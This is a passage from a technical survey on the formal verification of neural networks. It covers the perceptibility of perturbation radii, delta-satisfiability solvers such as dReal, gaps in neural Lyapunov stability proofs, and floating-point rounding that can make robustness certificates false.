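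In a CT scan, the same change in grey value can represent different changes in how strongly tissue absorbs X-rays, which radiologists measure in Hounsfield units. If the software maps a range of 400 units onto the 255 steps of the grey scale, a change of 4/255 is about 6 units. If it maps a range of 2,000 units, the same change is about 31. Knowing the fraction 4/255 is therefore not enough to judge whether a change could hide or imitate a lesion, which is a medical question.

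A certificate depends on the claim that 8/255 lies below ε*, which is weaker than the claim that 8/255 is imperceptible. A change that nobody can see does not alter the label people give, but a plainly visible change may not alter it either. Evidence about visibility therefore tests the stronger claim.

### Whether people notice a change of 8/255

Small changes to an image are not always invisible. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, showed bird photographs to 330 people and asked whether each one had been altered. They spotted over 80% of the images with changes of 8/255 and more than half of those with changes of 4/255.

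The researchers had shown participants examples beforehand, and four out of five images in the survey were altered, so people may have been more inclined to answer yes than they would be in ordinary life. But they almost always missed changes of 1/255, so they were not answering yes to everything.

Other studies found lower rates. In a trial with photographs of faces, *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) reports that participants answered correctly 61% of the time at 8/255 and did no better than chance at 4/255. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), people labeled each of 50 images, half of them altered by a newer attack, as altered or clean. They identified 27% of the altered images at 8/255 and 42% at 16/255.

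The studies behind the spread from 27% to over 80% used different images and procedures, but the spread may also be partly due to the ℓ∞ norm, which measures only the largest change to any pixel. *VeilLens* (2026) compared two attacks at 8/255 using LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two images look. One attack scored 7.7 times as high as the other because it changed 99% of the pixels, while the other changed 61%. Limiting each pixel's change to 8/255 therefore doesn't determine how visible the overall change is.

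*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) is the more informative study for certificates. The team attacked the most robust CIFAR-10 network of the time with changes of up to 8/255, and the network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three team members and the AI model GPT-4 labelled these altered images, and the team concluded that the original label no longer fitted 727 of them.

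In 39% of those 727 cases, most of the human raters gave the same wrong answer as the network, and the picture often showed a clear example of the wrong class. The rest were too ambiguous to label, so they do not count towards ε*. That leaves about 280 images, or 3% of the test set, for which ε*(x) appears to be no larger than 8/255. The raters were few and all belonged to the team, and CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide. On the other hand, nobody inspected the 7,371 images that the network got right, which could include more relabelled pictures.

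If the 3% is about right, 8/255 is only slightly too large for CIFAR-10. Any network with a certified accuracy above 97% at that radius must have a certificate for at least one image whose right answer changes inside the ball. The network trained for 8/255 in the 2026 verification competition had a certified accuracy of 35.5%, far below that level.

### The case for a common radius

When researchers compare methods, using the same radius matters more than choosing a perfect one. Bartoldson and colleagues raised the best accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 from 71% to 74%. These figures are comparable only because they use the same images, norm, radius and attack. Even Jacobsen and colleagues call robustness within a norm a useful benchmark task.

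Testing at a small fixed radius also exposes real faults. Redgrave and Czajka trained an ordinary CIFAR-10 network that labelled 92% of unaltered images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 39% under worst-case changes of 1/255 and to practically zero at 4/255. Nobody would want a classifier whose answer depends on one invisible step of brightness, so failure at 1/255 is a fault whatever the network is used for.

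There is some evidence that robustness at a borrowed radius also helps with changes it was not designed for. Mouton and colleagues trained medical classifiers to withstand changes of 4/255, then tested them on images with blur, altered contrast and other corruptions. On corrupted retinal scans, robust training gave a balanced accuracy (the average over the classes) of 61%, compared with 28% for ordinary training, and it helped on four of the five datasets. It lowered accuracy on clean images, from 83% to 73% for the retinal scans.

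These are good reasons to keep 8/255 on a leaderboard, but they do not show that a particular system is safe enough at that radius. The paper on decision trees proposes an algorithm that chooses the radius at which an attack reduces a model's accuracy by a set share. This would keep a benchmark from being trivially easy or impossibly hard, but it bases the radius on the model's weakness, and a safety requirement has to be based on the task.

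### A radius for a particular system

Suppose the braking system's camera adds independent Gaussian noise to each of the 150,528 values of an image, with a standard deviation of two steps. Most values change by less than four steps, but the ℓ∞ norm measures only the largest change. A ball therefore needs a radius r of about 11/255 to contain 99% of the noisy frames. That ball also contains every pattern an attacker could make by changing each value by up to eleven steps, and sensor noise would almost never produce those patterns. Certifying the whole ball is therefore a much stricter requirement than is needed to handle the noise.

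Changes in lighting show the mismatch more sharply. Adding the same amount b to every pixel value makes a picture brighter, and a vehicle remains a vehicle at b = 0.1, about 25 steps. An ℓ∞ ball of that radius would be far too large: Tramèr and colleagues cite a study in which changes of 25/255 reliably misled people about CIFAR-10 images. But the requirement doesn't need a ball. It can read

for all b with |b| ≤ 0.1, the image x + b·(1, …, 1) gets the same label as x.

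The brightness requirement covers a line of images instead of a ball, so it can allow large changes without including pictures of something else. A person can also judge the premise easily by looking at the brightest and darkest versions to see whether the vehicle is still visible. Engineers can write a similar requirement for rotation, with an angle in place of b.

Against an attacker, the limit has to come from what the attacker can do without being caught. For machines that read paper ballots, *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) treats changes of 8/255 as unnoticeable on a screen and 16/255 as unnoticeable on paper. In *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026), six US election security experts examined altered ballots and voted on which changes were imperceptible. Their limit in the ℓ∞ norm was also 16/255. Six people is a small panel,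 but they judged the ballots themselves, and a poll worker who might notice a strange ballot is part of the system's defences. Nobody inspects a car's camera images, so visibility would be a poor basis for the radius of its certificate.

For sensors other than cameras, engineers have begun to ask specialists which changes to the signal matter. Longuet, Elouazzani and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm*, studied software that looks for early signs of failure in a satellite's reaction wheels, the spinning discs that turn it. After discussions with domain experts, they chose random noise, a slow drift, missing data and a rescaled signal. They set the noise level relative to the signal's amplitude so that the number has a physical meaning.

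Other software first condenses the sensor's signal into histograms of changes in friction, which two small networks then classify. The proofs cover only the networks, so an engineer who knows the sensor's noise still has to work out how far that noise can move each bar of a histogram before choosing the region to certify.

Sometimes the task also requires the output to change. Collins Aerospace supplied the verification competition with networks that estimate the remaining life of aircraft components. Ladner and colleagues list robustness tasks, in which between 2 and 16 inputs change by 5% to 40%, and monotonicity tasks, which require the estimate to move in a consistent direction as an input increases. *IPC Project ForMuLA*, a 2023 collaboration between Collins and EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, had examined proofs of such properties on a life estimator for mechanical bearings.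 A monotonicity requirement that the estimate strictly fall as a bearing wears guards against the failure that Tramèr and colleagues found, because a network that ignores the wear cannot meet it.

The conditions a proof covers can be far from the conditions of use. *VerifIoU* (2024) considers an aircraft landing system in which one stage finds the runway in a camera image and a second stage locates its four corners. Each stage has its own verified limit for each kind of change to the image, and the whole system can rely only on the smaller of the two.

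| Change | Finding the runway | Locating the corners | Whole system |
|---|---|---|---|
| White noise | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 1 × 10⁻⁸ | 1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Brightness | 5 × 10⁻³ | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Contrast | 6 × 10⁻³ | 5 × 10⁻² | 6 × 10⁻³ |

On the usual scale from 0 to 1, an ordinary camera records pixel values in steps of about 0.004, so rounding to the nearest step can change a value by up to 0.002. The verified limit for white noise is about 200,000 times smaller than that rounding error, and the limit for brightness is an eighth of a step. The networks may tolerate larger changes than the verifier could prove, but these proofs do not cover the change in brightness when a cloud passes.

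The kinds of change in the table suit an aircraft, since noise, brightness and contrast all vary during an approach, but the sizes are those that the verifier could handle. To set a radius for landing, the designers would have to start from recorded approaches and the range of light in which the aircraft may land. If the proof fell short of that range, they would have to retrain the network or add another safeguard. *VerifIoU* suggests both remedies for the weakness it found.

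## Delta-satisfiability: proofs that allow a small numerical error

An engineer can turn a safety question into a formula about real numbers and give it to a solver, a program that searches for values that make the formula true. For the braking system, the formula might be true if the clearance is below zero at some speed between 0 and 20 m/s. If no such speed exists, the car always stops in time.

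Computers calculate with finitely many decimals, so a solver for such formulas usually must allow a small numerical error, δ. The way the engineer writes the formula determines whether this error can cause the solver to miss a collision or only to raise a false alarm.

### Why exact answers are out of reach

A formula is satisfiable over the real numbers if some choice of real values makes it true. For example, "x² + y² = 1 and y > x" is satisfiable, and "x² = −1" is not. If a formula's only operations are addition and multiplication, Alfred Tarski's algorithm can always decide whether it is satisfiable, though general methods like this can take extremely long.

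Models of physical systems also contain sines, exponentials and differential equations. Allowing sine makes the problem undecidable, meaning that no program can answer correctly for every formula. Because sin(πx) = 0 exactly when x is a whole number, a formula with sine can express that a polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers. No algorithm can decide whether such a solution exists for every polynomial equation.

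Limiting each variable to a bounded range removes this obstacle, because a bounded range contains only finitely many whole numbers. Another obstacle is that calculating a function's value to more and more decimals can't prove that it is exactly zero. If the result keeps coming out as 0.000…, a later decimal could still be nonzero. Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012) state in *δ-Decidability over the Reals* that for computable functions in general, both bounded ranges and a numerical slack are necessary.

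### Two possible answers

Gao and colleagues restored decidability by changing the question. Given a formula with bounded variables and a positive δ, the solver must return one of two answers:

- "unsat", if no values in the range satisfy the formula
- "δ-sat", if some values in the range satisfy its δ-weakening, a copy of the formula in which every constraint may miss by up to δ.

The δ-weakening of f(x) = 0 is |f(x)| ≤ δ, and the δ-weakening of g(x) ≥ 0 is g(x) ≥ −δ. The ranges of the variables do not change. A solver is δ-complete if it always finishes and its answer is always correct up to this weakening.

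The formula "some x in [−1, 1] has x² + 0.0005 = 0" is false because the left side is never below 0.0005. With δ = 0.001, the weakened formula requires only |x² + 0.0005| ≤ 0.001, which x = 0 satisfies, so the solver may correctly return either "unsat" or "δ-sat". With δ = 0.0001, no x satisfies even the weakened formula, so the solver must return "unsat".

| Original formula | δ-weakening | Permitted answers |
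|---|---|---|
| true | true | δ-sat |
| false | true | δ-sat or unsat |
| false | false | unsat |

An "unsat" answer is exact for any δ. The name "δ-sat" is misleading, because the original formula may still be unsatisfiable when the solver returns that answer. Neither answer establishes that the original formula is satisfiable.

The effect of a given δ depends on how the formula is written. Multiplying the equation above by 1,000 gives 1000x² + 0.5 = 0, which also has no solutions. But at δ = 0.001 the solver must now return "unsat", because the left side is always at least 0.5. Changing the unit of a constraint from metres to millimetres has the same effect.

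### Why the solver can always finish

The proof that this relaxed problem is decidable describes a simple, very slow solver. For a single equation f(x) = 0, it works as follows:

1. Lay a grid over the range, fine enough that f changes by less than δ/4 between any point and a nearby grid point.
2. Calculate f at every grid point with an error below δ/8.
3. If any calculated value is smaller in size than δ/2, return "δ-sat". Otherwise return "unsat".

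If a calculated value is below δ/2, the true value is below δ/2 + δ/8 = 5δ/8, so that grid point satisfies the weakened equation. If all calculated values are at least δ/2, the true values at the grid points are at least 3δ/8. Between grid points, f gets less than δ/4 closer to zero, so it stays more than δ/8 away from zero and the equation has no solution.

For x² + 0.0005 and δ = 0.001, a grid spacing of 0.000125 is fine enough and gives about 16,000 points. The true value at x = 0 is 0.0005, exactly the threshold δ/2, so which of the two correct answers the procedure returns depends on the rounding error.

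With six variables, the same spacing would need about 10²⁵ points. Better methods exist, but the problem is NP-complete when it includes functions such as sine and exponentials, so no known method is fast in every case. Differential equations can make it even harder.

### Branch and prune

Practical solvers replace the grid with boxes and use the interval arithmetic that also underlies interval bound propagation. To begin with, one box covers the whole range. The solver then repeats these steps:

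1. Take a box and prune it, which means cutting away parts where interval bounds show that some constraint cannot hold.
2. If nothing is left, discard the box.
3. If something is left and a side is still longer than a set length h, split the box in two and keep both parts for later.
4. If something is left and every side is shorter than h, stop and return "δ-sat".

If the solver runs out of boxes, it returns "unsat". Gao and colleagues illustrate pruning with the equation x − y² = 0, where x lies in [1, 2] and y in [0, 4]. When y is between 2 and 4, y² is between 4 and 16, so x − y² is between −15 and −2. Since this range excludes zero, the solver can cut the range of y to [0, 2] in one step, without testing individual points.

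The solver chooses the length h small enough that no constraint function changes by more than δ across a box of that size, so h is not a separate tolerance. If the bounds on the functions over such a box still include zero, every point in the box satisfies the weakened constraints. This requires interval bounds that tighten as boxes shrink, which ordinary interval arithmetic provides.

Gao and colleagues proved that the method is δ-complete only if pruning obeys three rules, and they give an example of what goes wrong without each:

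- Pruning must never enlarge a box. A procedure that kept restoring the original box would run for ever.
- A box that survives pruning must be one whose interval bounds include zero. Otherwise a procedure could shrink [−1, 1] to the single point 1 when solving x² + 1 = 0, and the solver would return "δ-sat" for a point that misses by 2.
- Pruning must never discard a true solution. A procedure that deleted every box would make the solver return "unsat" for every formula.

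The rule against discarding solutions matters most for a safety proof because breaking it can make an unsafe system look safe. Breaking the other two rules leads to an endless run or a false alarm.

The best-known solver of this kind is dReal, which Gao, Soonho Kong and Clarke presented in 2013. Such solvers also handle formulas with "and" and "or". They go through the combinations of constraints that would make the formula true and test each with branch and prune. An "unsat" result holds for the formula over exact real numbers, so it may not hold for a controller that rounds as it runs.

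### The same slack can be strict or lenient

Suppose a car brakes at 8 m/s² and detects an obstacle 25.005 m ahead. From speed v it needs v²/16 metres to stop, which is 25 m at 20 m/s. To prove the car safe, an engineer gives the solver a formula that describes a collision: "some v in [0, 20] has 25.005 − v²/16 < 0". The formula is false, since the car always has at least 5 mm to spare. With δ = 1 cm, however, the solver may return "δ-sat", because the weakened formula counts any clearance below 1 cm as a collision. The tolerance affects only "δ-sat" answers, so an "unsat" is a full proof that the car stops in time.

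Now suppose the engineer is still designing the car and wants a deceleration a between 4 and 8 m/s² that stops it from 20 m/s within 24.995 m. The formula "some a in [4, 8] has 24.995 − 200/a ≥ 0" now describes a success. It is also false, because even braking at 8 m/s² takes 25 m, which is 5 mm too far. But the weakened formula allows a clearance as low as −1 cm, so the solver may return "δ-sat" with a = 8. If the engineer treats this as a finished design, the car will touch the obstacle, so here the tolerance can let an unsafe design pass.

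The engineer can fix this by adding a margin of δ before the solver weakens the formula, replacing g(x) ≥ 0 with g(x) − δ ≥ 0. The solver then weakens the new formula to g(x) − δ ≥ −δ, which is equivalent to the original requirement, g(x) ≥ 0. A "δ-sat" result now guarantees that a design meeting the requirement exists. In the example, the formula becomes 24.995 − 200/a ≥ 0.01. Its weakened form is the original false statement, so the solver must return "unsat".

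This repair makes the tolerance strict instead of lenient, so the solver may now reject some safe designs. If the car detects the obstacle at 25.005 m, a = 8 is safe with 5 mm to spare, but the solver may reject it because it lacks the full centimetre of margin.

Gao and colleagues use the same idea in a second version of the problem, where the solver reports either that a statement is true or that its δ-strengthening is false. The "true" answer is exact. The δ-strengthening of g(x) > 0 is g(x) > δ. This version also covers statements that combine "some" and "all", which designers usually need, such as "some braking strength stops the car in time from all speeds in the range".

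The repair does not work for equations, because a design cannot satisfy f(x) = 0 by a margin that would cancel the slack. An engineer can often remove an equation by substitution, as the example did by writing the stopping distance as 200/a. Otherwise, the remaining option is to check the solver's design separately.

### Checking a system step by step

A controller acts over time, so a safety question usually concerns a sequence of states. Bounded model checking checks whether a system can reach an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps. The formula for n steps is true exactly when there are states x₀, x₁, …, xₙ such that x₀ is a permitted starting state, each later state follows from the one before, and xₙ is unsafe.

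This formula describes a failure, so "unsat" proves that no run is in an unsafe state after n steps. The engineer repeats the check for each smaller number of steps. A "δ-sat" answer comes with a sequence of states that shows how the system fails, or how it would fail if each constraint were off by up to δ.

An engineer can cover runs of any length by proposing an invariant, a set of states that the system should never leave. The solver then searches for a starting state outside the set, a step that leads out of it, or an unsafe state inside it. If it returns "unsat", none of these exists, so the system is always safe.

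### Whether a nearly unsafe system is unsafe

Gao and colleagues argue that the false alarms are useful too, because if a tiny perturbation would make a system unsafe, "it can hardly be regarded as safe in practice". They suggest choosing δ to match the errors the system is meant to tolerate.

This is convincing for a single physical quantity. A car that stops 5 mm short of a wall in a model with perfect brakes will probably hit a real wall, so the warning is useful. But the δ-weakening relaxes every constraint in the formula, which can produce failures that no real disturbance would cause.

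The allowed error can build up over many steps. Suppose the constraints describe a vehicle's position in metres and δ is 0.001. The weakened formula lets the position be wrong by 1 mm at each step, always in the most harmful direction. If these errors add up, the vehicle can be 10 cm off after 100 steps. If each step also magnifies the existing error by 10%, it can be 138 m off. When a failure occurs only if errors build up this way, it is weak evidence that a system whose real errors are random and partly cancel would fail.

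For some constraints, a small numerical error has no physical meaning. A model might use a variable m that equals 1 when the brakes are on and 0 when they are off, and multiply it by a braking force of 10,000 N. With δ = 0.001, the weakened formula allows m = 0.001, which would mean a force of 10 N from brakes that are off. The same δ also applies to quantities in different units. It allows an error of a millimetre in a position measured in metres and a thousandth of a radian in a direction. That error in direction shifts the aim by 10 cm at a distance of 100 m.

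The claim is therefore reasonable if every relaxed constraint describes something that could really be off by δ. Otherwise, a "δ-sat" result is a reason to inspect the reported failure or rerun the solver with a smaller δ.

An "unsat" answer doesn't show that a system can withstand errors of size δ, because "unsat" and "δ-sat" are both correct answers for a system that is safe but would fail under a perturbation of that size. To prove that the system can withstand such errors, the user must put the margin into the description of the failure, for example by asking whether the clearance can fall below 1 cm instead of below zero.

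For some true statements, making δ smaller never guarantees a proof. To prove that x² ≥ 0 on [−1, 1], the solver searches for an x with x² < 0. No such x exists, but x = 0 satisfies the weakened version x² < δ for every positive δ, so the solver may return "δ-sat" however small δ is. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that "δ-sat" is not directly useful in theorem proving, where robustness is not a concern. The same difficulty arises in one of the main uses of dReal for neural networks.

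### Proving that a system settles at a target

Many controllers have to bring a system to a target state and keep it there, such as a pendulum balanced upright or a drone hovering at one spot. The standard proof uses a Lyapunov function V, which assigns a number to every state x, much like the height of a marble in a bowl. If the target is x = 0, three conditions must hold:

- V(0) = 0.
- V(x) > 0 at every other state in the region.
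- V falls along every path the system takes, except at the target. In symbols, V̇(x) < 0 for x ≠ 0, where V̇ is the rate of change of V over time.

The marble can then only roll downhill, and it can come to rest only at the bottom. If all states with V(x) ≤ β lie inside the region, every path that starts in one of these states stays among them and converges to the target. Control engineers call this set of states a region of attraction.

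*Neural Lyapunov Control* (Chang, Roohi and Gao, 2020) trains a neural network to serve as the Lyapunov function V, together with the controller. After each round of training, dReal searches for states that violate the Lyapunov conditions. Any it finds are added to the training examples, and training resumes. If dReal returns "unsat", the conditions hold throughout the region it checked. Because the formula given to dReal describes a violation, the tolerance δ can't produce a false proof. It can produce a false counterexample, but that only adds a harmless training example.

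However, even a valid Lyapunov function has no margin at the target. Suppose x changes at the rate −x, the target is x = 0, and V(x) = x². Then V̇(x) = −2x², which is negative everywhere except at the target, so no x ≠ 0 satisfies the violation condition −2x² ≥ 0. But the weakened condition is −2x² ≥ −δ, which holds for all |x| ≤ √(δ/2). With δ = 0.01, that includes every state within 0.07 of the target.

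A smaller δ makes this set smaller but never empty. On any box that touches the target, the interval bounds on −2x² include zero, so the solver cannot discard the box. It keeps splitting until the box is smaller than h and then returns "δ-sat".

Chang and colleagues avoid this by not checking the neighbourhood of the target. They search for violations only where the sum of the squared coordinates is at least ε, which leaves out a ball of radius √ε. They describe the states inside the ball as physically insignificant disturbances.

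The size of the ball makes this hard to accept for all of the examples. For the pendulum, the final check used ε = 0.04, which gives the ball a radius of 0.2 in a region of radius 6. One coordinate is the angle in radians, so the ball includes states where the pendulum leans by up to about 11 degrees. For a two-link robot, the ball has a radius of 0.1 in a region of radius 0.5.

The team also relaxed the conditions slightly for that robot and for a landing aircraft after training converged, to avoid numerical problems in dReal. This makes the check more lenient, because "unsat" then proves only the relaxed conditions.

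### What remains unproved inside the ball

Outside the ball, V decreases, so every path that starts in the region of attraction eventually reaches the ball. The proof doesn't establish what happens inside the ball, where the system might settle at the target, settle somewhere else, or circle forever.

A path that enters the ball may also leave it again. Suppose V(x, y) = x² + 100y² and the ball has a radius of 0.1. Near the point (0, 0.1) on the ball's surface, V is almost 1. A path that leaves the ball there can reach a state almost 1 unit from the target, almost ten times the ball's radius, while V decreases the whole way, as the conditions require. The path must then return to the ball, but the conditions allow it to make the same trip again.

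Huang, Li and Yin (2026), in *Stability Verification for Switched Systems using Neural Multiple Lyapunov Functions*, also leave out a ball and state that every path will "enter and remain within" it. Their conditions imply that every path enters the ball, but not that it remains there, as the example shows. A path that has entered the ball can leave it, but stays within the smallest set of the form V(x) ≤ c that contains the ball.

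A published controller shows that the unchecked ball can hide a real fault. In one task, Chang and colleagues steered a vehicle around a circle. A vehicle that is exactly on the circle and pointing the right way has to keep its wheels turned to stay on it. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers*, found that the released code forces the steering to zero at exactly this state, so the vehicle would drive straight on and leave the circle. The target is therefore not a resting point of the system, and no path can settle there. A check that excludes the ball cannot detect this.

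Li and colleagues found the same kind of fault in the controllers released for a later method. One system should receive no control input at its target, but its controller applied 0.37.

### Shrinking or closing the hole

Li and colleagues still leave out a neighbourhood of the target, but theirs is the set of states with V(x) ≤ c₁ rather than a ball. They prove that V decreases along every path while its value is between c₁ and a larger value c₂, and they check that no path escapes through the edge of the region. Every path that starts with V(x) ≤ c₂ therefore enters the excluded set and cannot leave it, because V decreases everywhere just outside. The proof does not show whether the path converges to the target.

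Other researchers close the hole with a separate proof for the neighbourhood of the target. In the example above, the condition −2x² < 0 has no margin at x = 0. Dividing by x², the factor that vanishes at the target, gives −2 < 0, which is equivalent for every x ≠ 0 and has a margin of 2 everywhere.

Liu, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Learning and Verifying Maximal Neural Lyapunov Functions*, do this for systems with many variables. They split the system's motion into a linear part Ax and a remainder g(x), which near the target is much smaller than x. For the linear part, textbook methods supply a quadratic Lyapunov function xᵀPx. With a standard choice of P, its rate of change in the full system is

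−‖x‖² + 2xᵀPg(x),

and this is negative for x ≠ 0 if 2xᵀPg(x) ≤ k‖x‖² for some k below 1. At the target, both sides of that inequality are zero, so dReal may fail to confirm it. The team therefore checks the stronger condition 2‖P·Dg(x)‖ ≤ k, where Dg(x) is the matrix of slopes of g, throughout an ellipse-shaped set around the target. At the target the left side is 0, while k is 0.9999, so a small δ no longer matters.

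This proves convergence inside the ellipse. For the rest of the region, dReal checks that the neural Lyapunov function decreases until the path enters the ellipse. Together, the two proofs cover the whole region. For the Van der Pol oscillator, a standard test system, the best certified region covered 96% of the states from which the system converges.

*Physics-Informed Neural Network Lyapunov Functions* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2023), by the same team, applies the test to a pendulum with a fixed linear controller. dReal confirmed the condition for all states within a millisecond, which proves that this pendulum settles at its target from any starting state. The proof needed neither a neural network nor the excluded ball.

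The method assumes that the system is exponentially stable, meaning that near the target, its distance from the target shrinks at least as fast as a decaying exponential. Some stable systems converge more slowly. For example, if ẋ = −x³ and V(x) = x², then V̇(x) = −2x⁴. Dividing by x² leaves −2x², which still vanishes at the target, so one has to divide by x⁴ instead.

Liu (2026), in *Universal Approximation of Maximal Lyapunov Functions with Anchored Neural Networks*, handles such systems by building the right behaviour into the network. The Lyapunov function is V_p(x)·e^{G(x)}. The factor V_p, which Liu calls the anchor, is a simpler function already proved to work for the system's dominant behaviour near the target. G is a neural network adjusted so that G(0) = 0. Close to the target, e^{G(x)} is almost 1, so the product has the anchor's properties there, whatever the network has learned.

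This guarantees that the function decreases in some neighbourhood of the target, but that neighbourhood could be tiny. Liu therefore calculates an explicit bound for a ball of chosen size, using the slopes of G and the size of the terms that the anchor omits. If the bound is small enough, the function decreases throughout the ball, and a solver needs to check only the states outside it. Paths from anywhere in the certified region then converge to the target.

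| Method | Treatment of the neighbourhood | Proved inside it | Condition on the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues, Huang and colleagues | leave out a ball | nothing | none |
| Li and colleagues | leave out the states with V(x) ≤ c₁ | paths stay inside | none |
| Liu and colleagues | separate proof with a quadratic function | convergence to the target | exponentially stable |
| Liu | separate bound for an inner ball | convergence to the target | stable dominant behaviour near the target |

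Leaving a hole in the proof around the target point can be acceptable if the hole has the right shape and the task allows it. A drone that has to hover within 10 cm of a point needs a proof that it enters that zone and stays there, but not that it converges to the exact point. The method of Li and colleagues can supply such a proof. A ball-shaped hole of the same size would not be enough, because the drone could leave it again.

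The stronger proofs have come mostly from small systems. Liu used dReal to verify two systems with two variables each, which took 17 minutes and 6 minutes. For a system with ten variables, Liu only tested about a million random states. About half of them lay in the proposed region, and the function fell at all of those, but Liu describes this as numerical evidence, not a certificate.

Faster verifiers help with part of the problem. Li and colleagues extended α,β-CROWN, the winner of the 2026 competition, to check Lyapunov conditions. It took about 4 seconds on systems with two variables, while dReal took between 2 minutes and 11 hours. On a four-variable system, a cart that balances a pole, it took 21 hours and dReal gave no answer.

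For a drone model with six variables, α,β-CROWN ran for more than two days and proved the condition only in a thin band between V = 0.2 and V = 0.20001. This shows that the drone never leaves the set V(x) ≤ 0.2 once it is inside. The condition remains unproved within that set, which is almost the entire certified region, so the proof doesn't establish what the drone does there.

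## When the proof uses exact arithmetic and the deployed system rounds

Most robustness certificates, like dReal's "unsat" answers, assume exact arithmetic, so rounding in the deployed system acts as an unintended tolerance. This tolerance is lenient because a certificate can be correct for the network computed in exact arithmetic while the deployed network fails on the same input.

### Why the order of additions changes a result

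Computers usually store real numbers in floating-point form, as a limited number of significant digits and an exponent that sets the scale. According to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), the main machine-learning libraries typically use the 32-bit format, called single precision. Single precision holds 24 binary digits (about seven decimal digits), and double precision holds 53 (about sixteen). When a result needs more digits than the format holds, the processor rounds it to a number that fits.

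Double precision cannot store odd numbers above 2⁵³, so 2⁵³ + 1 rounds to 2⁵³. Evaluated from left to right, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ therefore gives 0, but 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1.

Each neuron in a large network adds up thousands of products. A graphics processor (GPU) splits such a sum into parts and adds them in parallel, and the split can depend on the hardware and on the batch, the group of inputs it processes together. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) describes how the same prompt can produce different text depending on what else is in the batch, even when a language model always picks the highest-scoring next token. If the two best tokens have almost equal scores, a rounding difference in the last digit is enough to change which one the model picks.

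*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared twelve combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. Results varied across these combinations in 16-bit formats, but single precision left almost no variation.

### Bounds for the ideal network and for the running one

Szász and colleagues call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds contain the outputs of the ideal network, which uses exact numbers. They call it practically sound if its bounds contain every output the deployed network can produce. Computing the bounds in exact arithmetic does not make a verifier practically sound.

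A careful interval verifier rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so its interval always contains the exact value. The interval may still miss the value the running network computes, depending on the order of the additions. For example, a computer that keeps three significant decimal digits might have to add 3, 3, 4, 1000 and −1000, whose exact sum is 10.

| Order of additions | Result on the running system | Verifier's interval |
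|---|---|---|
| 3 + 3 + 4 + 1000 − 1000 | 10 | [10, 10] |
| 1000 + 3 + 3 + 4 − 1000 | 0 | [0, 30] |

Adding in the first order gives partial sums of 6, 10 and 1010, which all fit into three significant digits, so nothing rounds. In the second order, the total rounds back to 1000 after each small number is added. If the verifier uses the first order and the deployed system uses the second, the verifier guarantees an output of exactly 10 and the system returns 0.

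Szász and colleagues proved that this problem affects standard floating-point formats in general. Interval bounds hold for the deployed network if the verifier uses the same order of additions, precision and rounding rule as the network. If the deployed system may add in any order, then for some inputs and some order of additions in the verifier, a possible output falls outside the interval.

A verifier could instead use the order that produces the lowest possible output, because the resulting lower bound holds for every other order. But the team suspects that finding this order is NP-hard, and has proved that simple rules, such as adding the largest numbers first, do not always find it.

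Even when the order of operations is fixed, it can be hard to find out. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* points out that ONNX, the file format in which the verification competition distributes its networks, does not record enough detail about the implementation. Some researchers therefore write the network out as a C program and check that. Murray notes that this approach is still limited to small networks. The largest network in one such benchmark has 170,000 parameters, and the program checkers solve few of the benchmark's tasks.

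To test existing tools, Szász and colleagues tampered with a digit classifier so that it mislabelled digits only at a particular precision or order of additions. One version labelled 98.11% of test digits correctly in double precision and 0.11% in single precision. The accuracy of another rose from 0.11% to 98.11% on the same GPU software when the batch grew from one image to ten.

The team ran eight verifiers in ten configurations. All of them detected the version that reacted to batch size, but all missed one version that reacted to precision and the hardest of the versions that reacted to order. The hardest order version never misbehaved in the eight environments the team tried, so missing it counts as a failure only if we consider other deployments that might exist. The missed precision version did misbehave, so missing it counts as a failure regardless.

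### False certificates on ordinary and tampered networks

Rounding affects a network's outputs even when nobody has tampered with the network, but the effect in an ordinary network is tiny. Murray investigated whether this effect is large enough to make the Lipschitz check produce false certificates. The check overestimates how fast the scores can change, and that overestimate might also cover the rounding error.

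The certifier in this study computes in exact fractions and has a formal proof of correctness, so any false certificate it issues must come from rounding in the network. Murray ran three searches on single-precision classifiers for handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (Fashion MNIST) and small photographs (CIFAR-10).

The first search looked for any false certificate by moving a test image across a decision boundary and then closing in on the boundary. It stopped after finding 30 for each of the three networks, all at ℓ2 radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. The largest of these radii is about 2,000 times smaller than one brightness step in one pixel, so no two different 8-bit images are that close together. When the networks ran in a 16-bit format, the radii reached 9 × 10⁻³, which is more than two brightness steps.

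The second search used the test images, at the standard radii of 0.3, 0.25 and 0.141. For each certified image, an attack searched within the radius for another 8-bit image that the running network labelled differently, and found none. Rounding error can make such a certificate false only if it exceeds both the image's spare margin and the amount by which the check overestimates the possible change. An attack can miss counterexamples, so this result is good evidence about these three networks but not a proof.

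In the third search, an adversary controlled the weights. Murray altered the digit classifier so that its rounding errors grew about a millionfold. Its accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at radius 0.3. For 24 of those, the attack found an image within the radius that received a different label. On altered versions of the other two networks, the attack refuted 204 (2.5%) and 370 (7.9%) of the certificates. All three counts are lower bounds.

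A certifier that assumes exact arithmetic cannot distinguish the altered networks from the ordinary ones, because its calculation is the same for both. A team therefore has some reason to ignore rounding at ordinary radii if it trained its own network in single precision, but not if it downloaded the weights from a stranger.

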